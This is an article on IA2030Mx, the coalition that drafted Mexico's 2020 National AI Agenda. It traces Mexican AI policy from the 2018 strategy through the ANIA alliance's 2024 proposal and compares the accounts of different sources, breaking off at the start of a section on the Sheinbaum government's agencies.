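# IA2030Mx and Mexico's national AI agenda

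## The 2018 strategy and the founding of the coalition

IA2030Mx is a coalition of Mexican universities, companies, start-ups, civil society groups and public bodies. It formed in 2018 to build a shared Mexican position on artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. In September 2020 it published the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial (the 2020 Agenda), a proposal for a national AI policy. Governments elsewhere usually write such policies themselves and consult outsiders, but the coalition wrote this one because the federal government that took office in December 2018 had let its predecessor's AI strategy lapse without replacing it. The coalition can neither pass laws nor spend public money, so the Mexican case is a test of how far a national plan can get when its writers lack those powers.

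### The readiness report

The coalition grew out of work that federal officials began in 2017, under President Enrique Peña Nieto, when they decided to develop Mexico's first AI strategy with civil society, business, universities and foreign partners. *Mexico* (Zapata and Gomez-Mont, 2020), a policy brief for the Latin American development bank CAF, gives the fullest account of what followed. CAF presents the brief as the recollections of people who led the effort from government and civil society. Enrique Zapata worked at CAF when it came out, and Constanza Gomez-Mont runs C Minds, a Mexican organisation that took part in nearly every step of the process. Their account is well informed, but they are describing their own work.

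According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, officials wanted to decide which foreign example Mexico should follow. The state controlled how AI developed in parts of Asia, North American governments mostly left it to companies, and Europe was building a strong regulatory framework. Latin America had not yet chosen, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont warned that countries there might end up following others with little or no say. They also cited an estimate that automation could affect 19% of jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, over 15 years.

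The first step was a readiness report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, which examined how well placed Mexico was to use AI and what it should do next. The Mexican and British governments commissioned it through the Prosperity Fund, a British government fund for economic development abroad. Other accounts, including *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021), name only the British Embassy in Mexico as the commissioning body. The embassy acts for the British government, so the accounts differ only on Mexico's part in the commission, and in both the money appears to be British. Chris Wolf, an embassy official, explained Britain's interest at a policy meeting described in Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*. He said that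 Mexico was a strategic partner and that Britain planned to fund joint work on business conditions, the digital economy and digital policy.

C Minds and Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments on technology, wrote the report. They first mapped the main actors in government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society, then interviewed people from each group. Cristina Martínez Pinto of C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that they interviewed 68 experts. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that more than 80 experts contributed views to the report. The larger figure may include people who contributed without a formal interview, but neither account explains the difference.

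The recommendations fell into five areas, with steps for the short, medium and long term. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, gives the main ones:

- **Governance, government and public services:** set up an AI steering group, and design an Office for AI to help departments carry out the national strategy.
- **Research and development:** create a national centre for AI research, bring universities and industry closer together, reform intellectual property law, and open a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies can share data.
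- **Capacity, skills and education:** train and certify civil servants, teach computational thinking in schools, take AI education beyond computer science, and add master's and doctoral programmes.
- **Data infrastructure:** maintain open government data, build datasets that represent Mexico, and update privacy law.
- **Ethics and regulation:** review competition law to take account of the value of data, and create an AI ethics council that would issue guidelines and award quality marks.

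Most of these steps required the state to act. Only a government could set up an office to work across federal departments, and only legislators could change privacy, competition or intellectual property law. Universities could add doctoral programmes and companies could share data on their own, but a coalition of volunteers could do little more than argue for the rest.

### The March 2018 strategy

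The Office of the President launched the AI strategy (the 2018 strategy) in March 2018, in collaboration with civil society and academia. It was the first in Latin America and, by Zepeda's count in *Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), the tenth in the world. Martínez Pinto dates the publication of the readiness report, which informed the strategy, to June, three months after the launch. Officials most likely worked from the findings before the full report came out. One action in the strategy was to put the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to the public, so the report's contents must have been largely settled by March.

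Zapata and Gomez-Mont list five actions:

1. Develop an inclusive governance framework by creating an AI sub-commission. The Office of the President would lead it, and industry, civil society, academia and some local governments would take part officially.
2. Identify how industry used AI and what it needed, through an exercise that the Mexican chamber of telecommunications companies would carry out, and collect good practice from within government.
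3. Open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation.
4. Support Mexican leadership on AI in international forums, including the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries.
5. Promote continuity from one administration to the next, by working with everyone interested towards an official national AI policy.

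The list is modest: four of the five actions concern organising, gathering information, consulting or representing, and the fifth shows that Mexico did not yet have an official policy. There is also no sign of funding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, gives no funding figure for Mexico. The government's March 2018 strategy was closer to a plan for developing a policy than to a policy, and it left much of the work for others to finish.

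The sub-commission was meant to be the centre of the arrangement. According to the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, its purpose was to set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate action across the public administration. It was created, and Martínez Pinto places it inside the Comisión Intersecretarial para el Desarrollo del Gobierno Electrónico (CIDGE), an existing body through which federal ministries coordinated their digital work.

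The most concrete product of this period was a set of general principles for AI in the federal administration, with a tool for assessing the risks of particular systems. The sub-commission issued both with the federal ministry responsible for the civil service and the president's digital strategy office, which Alejandra Lagunes, later a senator, had run under Peña Nieto. The OECD traces both to earlier Canadian models. An agency that followed the principles would monitor whether a system achieved the expected results and explain to users how it reached decisions and what its benefits and risks were. Designers would build in consent and control over personal data from the start and reduce the risk of discrimination from biased data, and people could dispute a decision.

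These documents came eight months after the strategy, though accounts of it tend to present them as part of the same package. The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, an entry in its policy database, dates them to November 2018, which left the outgoing government a month at most to apply them. The same entry classes them as self-regulation, along with codes of conduct and guidelines. That classification is hard to reconcile with Zapata and Gomez-Mont's larger claim that the government's actions built "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector, since a new administration could ignore the guide without repealing anything.

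The strategy is harder to document than the principles because the OECD could not later obtain its text. International surveys have tended to use other documents in its place. DataGovHub treats the readiness report as the national strategy. *The AI Index* instead refers readers to a 2019 summary of the coalition's agenda and names IA2030Mx and the federal economy ministry as responsible. A reference to "Mexico's AI strategy" can therefore mean different documents.

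### Who founded IA2030Mx

The coalition formed in the same year as the strategy, and Zepeda dates its beginnings to the start of 2018. Martínez Pinto describes the coalition and the sub-commission as the two bodies that came out of the readiness report's recommendations. The sub-commission would coordinate ministries from within, and the coalition would bring together everyone else with a stake in the subject. Policy specialists call this kind of coalition multistakeholder, meaning that government, business, universities and civil society all take part and none of them is in charge alone.

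Accounts of the founding disagree on two points, one of which is the number of founding institutions. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda*, another database entry, gives nine "from all sectors", while Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the collaboration started with ten. Neither source lists the founders, and C Minds is the only one that they or Martínez Pinto name. The tenth could be a government office that the OECD entry does not count, or a member that joined in the first months.

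The other, more important disagreement is about who started the coalition. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it in partnership with institutions from industry, civil society and academia. The OECD's database entry calls it a "citizen coalition" and doesn't give the government a special role. The first account implies that IA2030Mx began as an instrument of federal policy and later had to manage without its government sponsor, while the second implies that it was independent from the start.

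Most of the evidence supports a joint founding in which government took part. According to the OECD's regional study, institutions from industry, civil society, academia and government launched the coalition together. Zepeda lists government agencies, citizens, experts and start-ups among its founders, and García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez describe a movement of public and private institutions and individual professionals. The claim that "the government launched" the coalition goes further than these accounts, and it comes from a brief written partly to set out that government's achievements. The label "citizen coalition" understates the government's role in the founding, when federal officials were promoting both the strategy and the coalition. It better fits what IA2030Mx became after December 2018.

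Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that the coalition was meant to coordinate efforts, build a single voice on AI and keep up action on the subject. In 2019, Zepeda quoted the phrase "shared responsibility between the government, academia, industries and citizens" from its website. Flores (2025), in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, takes a fuller list of aims from the same site. The coalition wanted to deepen debate about the opportunities and problems of AI and turn that debate into action, make knowledge of AI available to everyone, spread uses of the technology that would benefit Mexicans, and adapt the OECD's AI principles to Mexican conditions. The OECD adopted those principles in 2019, so the coalition must have added that last aim after its founding.

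The coalition grew quickly, and by mid-2020 more than 110 institutions across the country were taking part, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont. The figure is evidence of reach, but it does not show how many members did any of the work. Martínez Pinto also reported that an early national survey drew over 1,500 respondents, with every Mexican state represented. The OECD describes the survey as a public consultation on AI, and consultation was the third action in the government's strategy. The coalition was thus already carrying out part of what the Office of the President had promised in March 2018.

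### The change of government

Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency in July 2018 and took office on 1 December. Much of the federal government's digital work then stopped. Zapata and Gomez-Mont attribute this to a shift in policy priorities, and the OECD repeats the explanation, citing officials who had worked on the strategy. They had just lost backing for their project, but less involved observers saw much the same thing. In October 2019 Zepeda wrote that nobody knew how the new president would handle the strategy's implementation. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez found in 2021 that López Obrador had still not followed up on the creation of a national AI strategy.

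The last of the strategy's five actions was continuity between administrations, and Martínez Pinto named changes of administration, federal and local, as the main obstacle to creating and sustaining a strategy. Yet the work inside government was easy to abandon. The strategy came from the Office of the President, which was also supposed to lead the sub-commission, and the principles were voluntary. Once a president with other priorities took office, the work had no patron and could stop without the new government abolishing any of it.

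IA2030Mx did not depend on the presidency in this way, because its members were universities, companies and associations with their own staff and their own reasons to care about AI. According to the OECD's database entry, the coalition's own board set its objectives from the start. C Minds had co-written the readiness report before co-founding the coalition, so the knowledge behind the 2018 strategy did not leave with the officials. Gomez-Mont and Zapata wrote in 2020 that the coalition's work was "stronger than ever". That claim is partly promotional, since one of them headed a founding member, but the coalition had by then kept going for a year and a half under a government that showed little interest in AI.

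Because it was independent, the coalition could consult, recommend and lobby, but it could not create the Office for AI or the ethics council that the readiness report had called for. Its members instead took part in legislative initiatives on AI in Congress and took up the task that the fifth action had left open, a national policy that could outlast a single administration. At the end of 2019, the coalition began drafting recommendations for this policy in six working groups that C Minds chaired.

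## How the 2020 Agenda was written and what it recommends

The six working groups started with a national survey the coalition had already run and a strategy outline that existed by 2019. They turned this material into recommendations, which the coalition published as the 2020 Agenda in September 2020. Zapata and Gomez-Mont call the approach "bottom-up", meaning that people who developed, studied or used AI, rather than a ministry, would propose the policy.

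### From the survey to publication

The coalition used the survey as its national consultation. Respondents came from every state, but they may not have been representative of the population, since people who answer questions about AI policy usually already have some interest in the subject.

The survey also took place before the working groups had a draft to share. In 2019, by contrast, Uruguay's digital government agency consulted the public on general principles until 22 April and then on the strategy itself until 25 June, according to García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez. Respondents to the Mexican survey could help shape what came later, but unlike Uruguayans, they could not object to particular proposals.

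In its 2021 recommendations on AI, the advisory council of the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), then Mexico's telecommunications regulator, wrote that representatives of civil society, universities, industry and government had outlined a national AI strategy in 2019. The council did not name IA2030Mx as the author, but the description fits the coalition, and Stanford's *AI Index* refers to a summary of the coalition's agenda from 2019.

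Each working group had one theme, and five of the six themes closely follow the areas of the 2018 readiness report: ethics, government, research, skills and data. The coalition added cybersecurity to the data theme, and only the sixth theme, Mexicans abroad, was entirely new. The themes were similar because C Minds had co-written the readiness report and now chaired the groups. Interviews with experts in 2018 had therefore largely fixed the Agenda's structure before the survey's respondents gave their views.

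Besides C Minds, one person is publicly credited for the Agenda. *Una transformación real con inteligencia artificial*, an audiobook script by two AI developers, introduces Cristina Martínez of "Policy Lab" as one of the Agenda's creators. She is almost certainly the Cristina Martínez Pinto who had earlier spoken for C Minds. The script also says that the coalition aligned its work with the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, the global development goals that governments adopted in 2015.

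Flores lists the coalition's members as practitioners, academic institutions, companies, start-ups, public agencies, other organisations and the media. The list does not mention trade unions, although "organisations" could include them. Their absence would matter because Zapata and Gomez-Mont had cited the threat of automation to jobs as a reason for having a strategy, and none of the six themes is about work.

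Government was probably the weakest participant. The IFT's advisory council wrote that several organisations with academic and business members were promoting action on AI, but that their efforts were insufficient without continuous and coordinated government participation. The council was describing such organisations in general, and IA2030Mx did have public agencies as members. However, sending someone to a working group does not commit an agency to carrying out the group's recommendations.

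Catalogues give different dates and authors for the Agenda. The Australian National University's archive lists it as the OECD's *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* (2018). The mistake probably comes from the OECD web page through which the archive got the file, *Mexico, Mexican National AI Agenda (2018-2030)* (2022), whose title includes 2018, the year the coalition was founded. In one of its own reference lists, the OECD credits the document to the coalition and dates it to 2020. The IFT's advisory council also dates the release to late 2020.

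### What the coalition recommended

Accounts of the Agenda's purpose differ in emphasis. According to the OECD's database entry, the coalition wanted AI to make companies more competitive, contribute to inclusive development and narrow inequality. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez don't mention competitiveness and describe the aim as researching, developing and using AI to reduce inequality and ease social and environmental problems.

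García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez give the fullest secondary account of the recommendations, but they merge the Agenda's goals with those of the 2018 readiness report to give a single picture of the strategy Mexico was planning. Any goal on their list could therefore come from either document or both. They also sort the goals by short, medium and long term rather than by theme, so matching goals to themes takes some interpretation.

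García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez's account of ethics and human rights is easier to use, because they cite the Agenda separately. The coalition considered how AI affects freedom of expression, privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and wanted the human rights approach revised continually as the technology advanced. They cite only the readiness report for the proposed AI ethics council, however, so it is unclear whether the coalition repeated the idea in 2020. The ethical proposals in their summary of the Chilean government's draft policy are more specific and include transparency standards for algorithms in critical uses. The Chilean draft covers effects on work and gender under separate headings.

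On governance, García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez say that the coalition wanted to identify best practices in government and develop a strong governance framework, but both aims were already in the 2018 strategy. The OECD's database entry also lists five objectives for the Agenda that match the 2018 strategy's five actions in almost the same words. One of them is to open the readiness report's recommendations to public consultation, which is an odd objective for a document the coalition wrote after its own consultation. Whoever completed the entry probably copied the list from the earlier strategy, so the entry is poor evidence of what the governance group proposed.

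The IFT's advisory council counts five themes in the Agenda rather than six because it groups ethics with governance, government and public services. Its list still covers every subject.

The goals for research and development are more concrete. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez list an international scientific advisory committee as a short-term goal and a national AI centre, with branches in the states, as a medium-term one. In the long term, Mexico would form strategic alliances and strengthen its international position through joint projects. Universities could organise a committee or a joint project themselves, but a national centre with state branches would need steady public money. In 2025, Flores named the federal austerity policy as an obstacle to AI initiatives in Mexico and argued that it keeps the country a user of foreign technology.

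For skills and education, the list contains one exercise in three stages. It would start with what professionals and undergraduates in computing and applied mathematics know about the mathematical and computational foundations of AI, then extend to other engineers who could benefit from AI in the medium term and to the general public in the long term. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez use the word *caracterización*, which could mean measuring what people know or defining what they ought to know. Universities could do either for their own students without waiting for the federal government, but they would still need to provide the training itself.

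Two other goals fit the theme of Mexicans abroad, which García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez leave out of their combined list of areas. The short-term goal is a chatbot to make official paperwork easier. The medium-term goal is to renew a course on internet technology and policy with DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats. Both would suit the foreign ministry, which runs Mexico's consulates.

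The ministry was developing such a chatbot at about this time. According to *Una transformación real con inteligencia artificial*, Diego Flores, the ministry's director of new technologies, wanted to give Mexicans abroad help with official procedures at any hour. Students at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México were building the chatbot. The tentative plan was for a first version to help roughly 75% to 80% of Mexicans abroad in the first quarter of 2021. That account does not link the project to the Agenda, but the resemblance suggests that the goal described work already under way, which would make it one of the easiest on the list to achieve.

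### One proposal in detail: data and the economy

The goals on data are meant to reduce the Mexican economy's dependence on poorly paid labour. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez describe the long-term goal as a transition to a service economy based on data, information and knowledge.

The process would start with a review of data protection law to give people more access to data, subject to ethical criteria and the protection of privacy. Developers need data to build AI systems, and those who cannot lawfully obtain Mexican data have to do without it or use data from elsewhere. In the medium term, the government would review, update and carry out the National Cybersecurity Strategy. Wider access to data also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse, so it makes sense for this step to follow the first.

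The state would have to do most of this work, since Congress would have to amend the law and the government would have to revise its cybersecurity strategy. Companies would then have to use the data to create better-paid jobs.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Better access to data might help Mexican firms develop new services, but it might equally help foreign firms that already have the computing power and staff to use it. The new jobs also would not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. The skills goals could help if training followed, but they reach the general public only in the long term. The review also has two aims that can conflict, because stronger privacy rules often restrict access to data. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez do not report how the coalition would have settled such conflicts.

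### The Agenda as a plan

According to the OECD, the coalition set out to produce an action plan to serve government, universities, civil society and industry. Its users would need to know who should do what, by when and with what money, and how to tell whether the plan had worked.

The three horizons put the goals in order, but García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez give no dates for them, so a reader in 2023 could not have used their list to tell whether the national AI centre was late.

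The OECD's database entry gives an estimated budget of €120,000 a year. That might pay for a small secretariat but could not fund a national research centre with branches in the states, so the figure most likely covers the coalition's own activities. Zapata and Gomez-Mont concluded from the Mexican experience that public and private funding was "critical" to a lasting AI strategy.

The same entry misleadingly lists the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) and "other actors" as responsible for carrying out the Agenda. ANIA is a separate alliance that formed around Senator Alejandra Lagunes in 2023, so the coalition cannot have assigned it any tasks in 2020, and someone must have added the name later. The entry lists IA2030Mx and the federal economy ministry as responsible for developing the strategy, but it does not specify which of them would be responsible for any particular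 goal.

The OECD reports that the coalition's board produces a progress report on the Agenda and that an evaluation has taken place, though its results are not public. The board had also set itself specific, measurable objectives in three areas, which the OECD describes as achievable with the group's own means. These objectives could show whether IA2030Mx was doing its job, but not whether Congress had changed the privacy law or the government had opened a research centre.

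The Agenda lacked a tracking schedule like the one in Colombia's policy, which the Colombian government approved in late 2019 through its national council for economic and social policy. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez report that this schedule supports the policy's goals by tracking the completion of each action and the money spent on it. A government can draw up such a schedule because it controls the ministries and the budget. IA2030Mx controlled neither, so it could only have asked federal bodies to meet deadlines.

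The coalition could still have addressed each request to a particular body, as the IFT's advisory council did in 2021. The council kept its recommendations within the regulator's legal powers. For example, it recommended that the regulator propose a coordination agreement with the federal competition authority so that both could build the expertise they would need to deal with AI. It also recommended that the regulator consider whether the law could require companies to keep records explaining their algorithms. The council had no more power to enforce its advice than the coalition did, but it made clear who was meant to act on it.

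## From the 2020 Agenda to the Senate proposal of 2024

### The Agenda's official standing

The federal government never adopted the 2020 Agenda as policy, although Mexico included it among the initiatives it submitted to the OECD's AI policy database. The OECD and CAF could not get the government to clarify whether the Agenda was official, so their 2022 study of AI strategies across the region, *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, leaves the question open.

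The OECD database entry, however, classes the Agenda as a national AI strategy and gives its status as "active". It also records a budget, progress reports and an unpublished evaluation, but these appear to be the coalition's own, so they are not evidence that a ministry had taken on the Agenda's goals.

UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), however, lists the Agenda among earlier Mexican initiatives but concludes that the country had no AI plan or strategy. The federal digital strategy for 2021–2024 did not cover AI. In 2025, Secihti, the federal science ministry, also stated in slides that Mexico had no national strategy and described the Agenda as a 2020 proposal. It labeled the Agenda with the acronym ANIA, which belongs to an alliance formed three years after the Agenda was proposed.

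*Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why the Agenda failed to become policy. Some of its nine authors had represented Mexico as experts in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, and others belonged to a feminist AI research network. They write that the Agenda acknowledged the support of only one government official, the head of an economic intelligence unit in the economy ministry, along with contributions from the foreign ministry. This probably explains why the OECD's database lists the economy ministry alongside the coalition.

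Ricaurte and colleagues list five obstacles to adoption. The relevant ministries were not broadly and formally involved, and no public official or body took responsibility from the start for carrying out the Agenda. The Agenda also lacked an action plan that said which institutions would find the money, do the work and monitor the results. The process included few human rights specialists and few organisations representing people whom AI might harm. Finally, funding from the British Embassy led some people to question whether the national strategy was legitimate.

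The first three obstacles all stem from the lack of a government owner, but having one might not have been enough. In May 2019 the communications ministry published the conclusions of its AI discussions with universities, companies, civil society and different levels of government, including a call for a roadmap identifying the people, programmes and projects involved. Ricaurte and colleagues report that nobody followed this up after the responsible under-secretariat disappeared in August 2020, a month before the Agenda came out. Since a proposal from inside the government also lapsed, better drafting alone would probably not have saved the coalition's proposal.

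In 2021, the advisory council of the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones had also pointed to the lack of steady government participation. It found no AI policy work among the planned actions for the federal digital strategy. It argued that coordination was essential because many authorities at different levels of government would have to act.

Flores is much more positive about the coalition. She credits it with "significant achievements" in research, innovation and Mexico's international presence, and says it helped train specialists through courses and scholarships. But she names no research projects or scholarships and does not say how many people it trained. Her only source on the coalition is its undated website, and she repeatedly misnames the coalition "IA2023Mx". Mexican universities would have done AI research anyway, so her account does not show what the coalition added.

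### The coalition after 2020

The coalition's last well-documented activity was publishing the Agenda in September 2020. The OECD and CAF wrote in 2022 that its work was continuing, but did not describe it. Flores still called it "ongoing" in 2025.

The coalition's leading members are easier to trace. Cristina Martínez Pinto, one of its co-founders, left C Minds during the pandemic to set up PIT Policy Lab, which the Beeck Center's *Advisory Board* page describes as C Minds' first spin-out. The lab later worked with the state government of Guanajuato and UNESCO on an AI roadmap for the state, *Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética* (2024). The roadmap turns general ethical principles into steps for government, universities and companies. Unlike the 2020 Agenda, it had a government co-author from the start.

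Claudia del Pozo, who managed the Agenda, took a similar path. According to her Wilson Center profile, the area she directed at C Minds became an independent think tank, Eon Institute, in the summer of 2023. She remained a senior consultant to C Minds.

Constanza Gomez-Mont continued to run C Minds but also worked internationally. In her first-person World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez Mont*, she says she belonged to the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted in 2021. She also became director of NaturaTech LAC, a regional project to protect biodiversity, according to illuminem's *Constanza Gomez Mont*.

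All three stayed active in public policy, but mostly through organisations with their own projects and funders. This may be why the coalition gradually disappeared from public view without announcing that it had closed. It had relied heavily on C Minds, and by the summer of 2023 two of the people who had done much of its work were running separate organisations.

### A new alliance in the Senate

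Interest in AI policy revived in Congress in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Senate's science and technology committee held its first public discussion of AI on 15 March, and Senator Alejandra Lagunes launched ANIA in the Senate on 20 April.

The following month, Senator Lagunes Soto Ruíz proposed that the Senate ask the federal government what had become of the 2018 strategy and urge it to update the strategy if necessary (*Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, 2023). More than a third of the seven-page motion summarises an American study of how language models might affect jobs. The offices she wanted to question included the president's digital strategy office, which she had once run and which had started work on the 2018 strategy. She argued that Mexico's early progress had not led to a government-wide policy. Her list of advances since 2018 includes laws and a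 university laboratory but not the 2020 Agenda, so even a senator trying to revive national AI policy did not treat the Agenda as its starting point.

Like IA2030Mx, ANIA brought together universities, companies, public bodies and civil society. Tec de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial responsable* reports that Cisco, HP, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Meta and several universities attended ANIA's second national meeting. ANIA's work consisted of expert round tables, public training, case studies and international cooperation.

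IA2030Mx and ANIA differed mainly in who convened them. Several institutions had founded IA2030Mx together, and its members approached Congress from outside. ANIA was convened and coordinated by a sitting senator, Lagunes, and legislators joined its round tables. When the round tables ended, Lagunes presented the conclusions, and the news site Vocero reported that she wanted them to inform new legislation. She could put ANIA's ideas before other senators directly, but ANIA had no more power than IA2030Mx to pass a law or direct a ministry.

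This access also depended heavily on one politician, much as the 2018 strategy had depended on one president. But ANIA still had access to legislators after a new Congress took office in September 2024. In April 2025, it presented a report on its work to the Senate's AI commission, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025).

That report, *ANIA Mexico Use Case* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), is the clearest sign of overlap between the two groups, since one of its authors had co-founded IA2030Mx. The British Embassy is another link. The OECD's database entry on the alliance, *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, describes work with the embassy to encourage technical exchange and update the picture of AI in Mexico. People and partners carried over, but these connections do not make ANIA the coalition's formal successor.

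### UNESCO's assessment

In June 2023 ANIA asked UNESCO to help study how ready Mexico was to develop and use AI ethically. UNESCO had designed a standard method for such studies to help countries apply its recommendation on AI ethics. Centro-i, a Mexican organisation, applied the method through 18 round tables on six themes. More than 250 people and organisations contributed, including legislators, federal and state officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. ANIA's exercise had a much closer connection to Congress than the 2020 Agenda did, but it was not obviously broader, because UNESCO credits the Agenda with more than 400 contributors.

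The findings were mixed. Mexico had strong laws on privacy and access to public information, and an independent institute, INAI, to enforce them. But no authority had clear responsibility for AI, and the federal budget had no line for it. Between 2018 and 2023, federal spending on information technology had fallen from 0.69% to 0.56% of programmable expenditure, the part of the budget that pays for public programmes and services.

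UNESCO recommended that Mexico take four steps. The first was to map who was developing and using AI, and the second was to build a legal framework from existing rules, adding new ones where necessary. The third was to design institutions to govern AI, with government, universities, industry and civil society all involved in decisions. The last was to issue a national strategy covering cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and retraining, and infrastructure. The readiness report had called for several of the same measures in 2018, including a governing body and changes to the law.

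### Mexico's fall in the readiness rankings

UNESCO also cited Mexico's fall in the rankings of an international index of how prepared governments are to use AI. Oxford Insights, which co-wrote the 2018 readiness report, publishes the index. Mexico ranked 22nd of 35 countries in the first edition, which UNESCO dates to 2017, and 68th of 193 in 2023.

The 46-place fall between the two rankings means very little. The first edition covered only OECD members, and 158 more countries had joined the comparison by 2023, so a country could drop dozens of places simply because new entrants scored higher.

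A fairer comparison covers only the 35 OECD countries ranked in the first edition. Thirteen of them, including Chile, Poland and Luxembourg, ranked below Mexico in that edition, and UNESCO reports that all thirteen had overtaken it by 2023. Mexico had therefore fallen to the bottom of the group, or close to it. It scored 50.37, below Brazil (63.7) and Chile (61.95).

This is good evidence that Mexico lost ground on what the index measures, but not that the lapse of the 2018 strategy caused the decline. Mexico ranked 22nd before the strategy existed, so the strategy cannot explain that rank. Having a strategic vision for AI also raises a government's score on the index, so lacking a strategy lowers a country's score by definition. Mexico scored lower on government (43.08) than on infrastructure and data (68.49), but lowest on technology (39.55), which a strategy could improve only slowly.

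By contrast, indicelatam.cl's *Ficha Mexico* (2024), part of a regional AI index, ranked Mexico sixth, with an above-average score, even though the country still had no national strategy. Mexico's score for international engagement fell by 25 points because the index had added new indicators.

### The 2024 proposal

ANIA published its Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030 (the 2024 proposal) in May 2024, near the end of López Obrador's term. The 2018 strategy had also appeared late in a presidency, and Ricaurte and colleagues argue that this timing left it no chance of being carried out. ANIA tried to take advantage of the timing by writing for the next government. In December 2023, Vocero had already reported a call in the Senate for the next president's national development plan to include AI.

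The proposal contains eight public policy recommendations, with 56 actions to carry them out, and further recommendations on regulation, governance and indicators. *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México* (Robles Belmont and Sued, 2026) summarises the main ones. The government would include AI in the national development plan and the national digital strategy. Schools and universities would teach it at every level, and workers would receive continuous training in digital and social skills. The proposal also calls for more spending on research, centres of excellence in AI, and controlled spaces for testing new cybersecurity technology.

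Much of this was also in the 2020 Agenda, including skills, research, data and cybersecurity. But ANIA's round tables, unlike the coalition's six working groups, included labour markets and gender in their themes, and they dropped the theme of Mexicans abroad.

INAI's commissioners led the presentation in the Senate, and Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credits the institute with the launch. The Legal 500's *Mexico Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for lawyers, makes a more serious mistake by stating that Mexico had "recently enacted" the agenda, which had not been enacted. Like the 2020 Agenda, it was a detailed document with an official-sounding title, so it was easy to mistake for government policy.

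### Two criticisms

Robles Belmont and Sued argue that the 2024 proposal treats AI as something for Mexico to adopt rather than develop. They compare it with two OECD reports, one on national computing capacity and the other on the future risks and benefits of AI. The reports give the state an active role in paying for large-scale computing and restricting dangerous uses. The ANIA proposal concentrates on education and open-source software, leaves large-scale computing mainly to private investment, and puts raising awareness of risks ahead of regulating them. Robles Belmont and Sued conclude that this approach would make it easier for foreign capital to enter Mexico than for the country to build its own scientific capacity.

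The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a report devoted to computing will cover it in more detail than a general policy agenda. Robles Belmont and Sued themselves note that the proposal also recommends research spending, centres of excellence and greater technological sovereignty. Still, their point about computing matters, because researchers cannot train large AI models without it, and a centre of excellence that rents foreign computers depends on foreign suppliers.

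Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda defended ANIA before this criticism appeared and do not answer it. They present the alliance as a model for other Latin American countries, and cite a training programme with more than 3,000 participants and 14 documented AI projects. These are more concrete results than Flores offers for IA2030Mx. But training people and documenting projects can serve a policy of adopting AI, and they produced their study in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI.

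Ricaurte and colleagues, writing in August 2024, object more to who took part. They call ANIA's round tables an important effort and accept that it was too early to judge their influence on policy. However, they say that the groups most at risk of discrimination were not represented, despite the many participants from industry and universities. UNESCO describes an open call for participants, and one of the themes was gender and inclusion, which partly answers this criticism. But an open call still favours people who hear about it and have time to take part, and participants can discuss a group without any of its members being present.

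Ricaurte and colleagues want a "sovereign" policy, meaning one that follows the interests of Mexican society without foreign interference and puts human rights at its centre. Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, migrants, platform workers and others would help make decisions throughout, while industry would take part without dominating. The policy would regulate police and military uses of AI, protect workers and invest in public computing infrastructure. It would also come with an action plan that named the responsible institutions and set budgets and indicators, which the 2020 Agenda had lacked.

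Such a process would be slower and more expensive than ANIA's, and Ricaurte and colleagues do not show that participants with such different interests would agree on a plan. Like ANIA, they needed someone in government to act on their advice, and they addressed their paper mainly to the incoming president, Claudia Sheinbaum, and to whoever would run her digital agenda.

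## Federal AI policy under the Sheinbaum government

Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024, and her government resumed the AI policy work that López Obrador's government had dropped. Two federal agencies led on AI, and one of them wrote a national plan, the Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA). The plan describes public investments far larger than IA2030Mx could have funded, but like the 2020 Agenda, it is not binding. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the general AI law that a Senate commission had announced.

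### The agencies in charge

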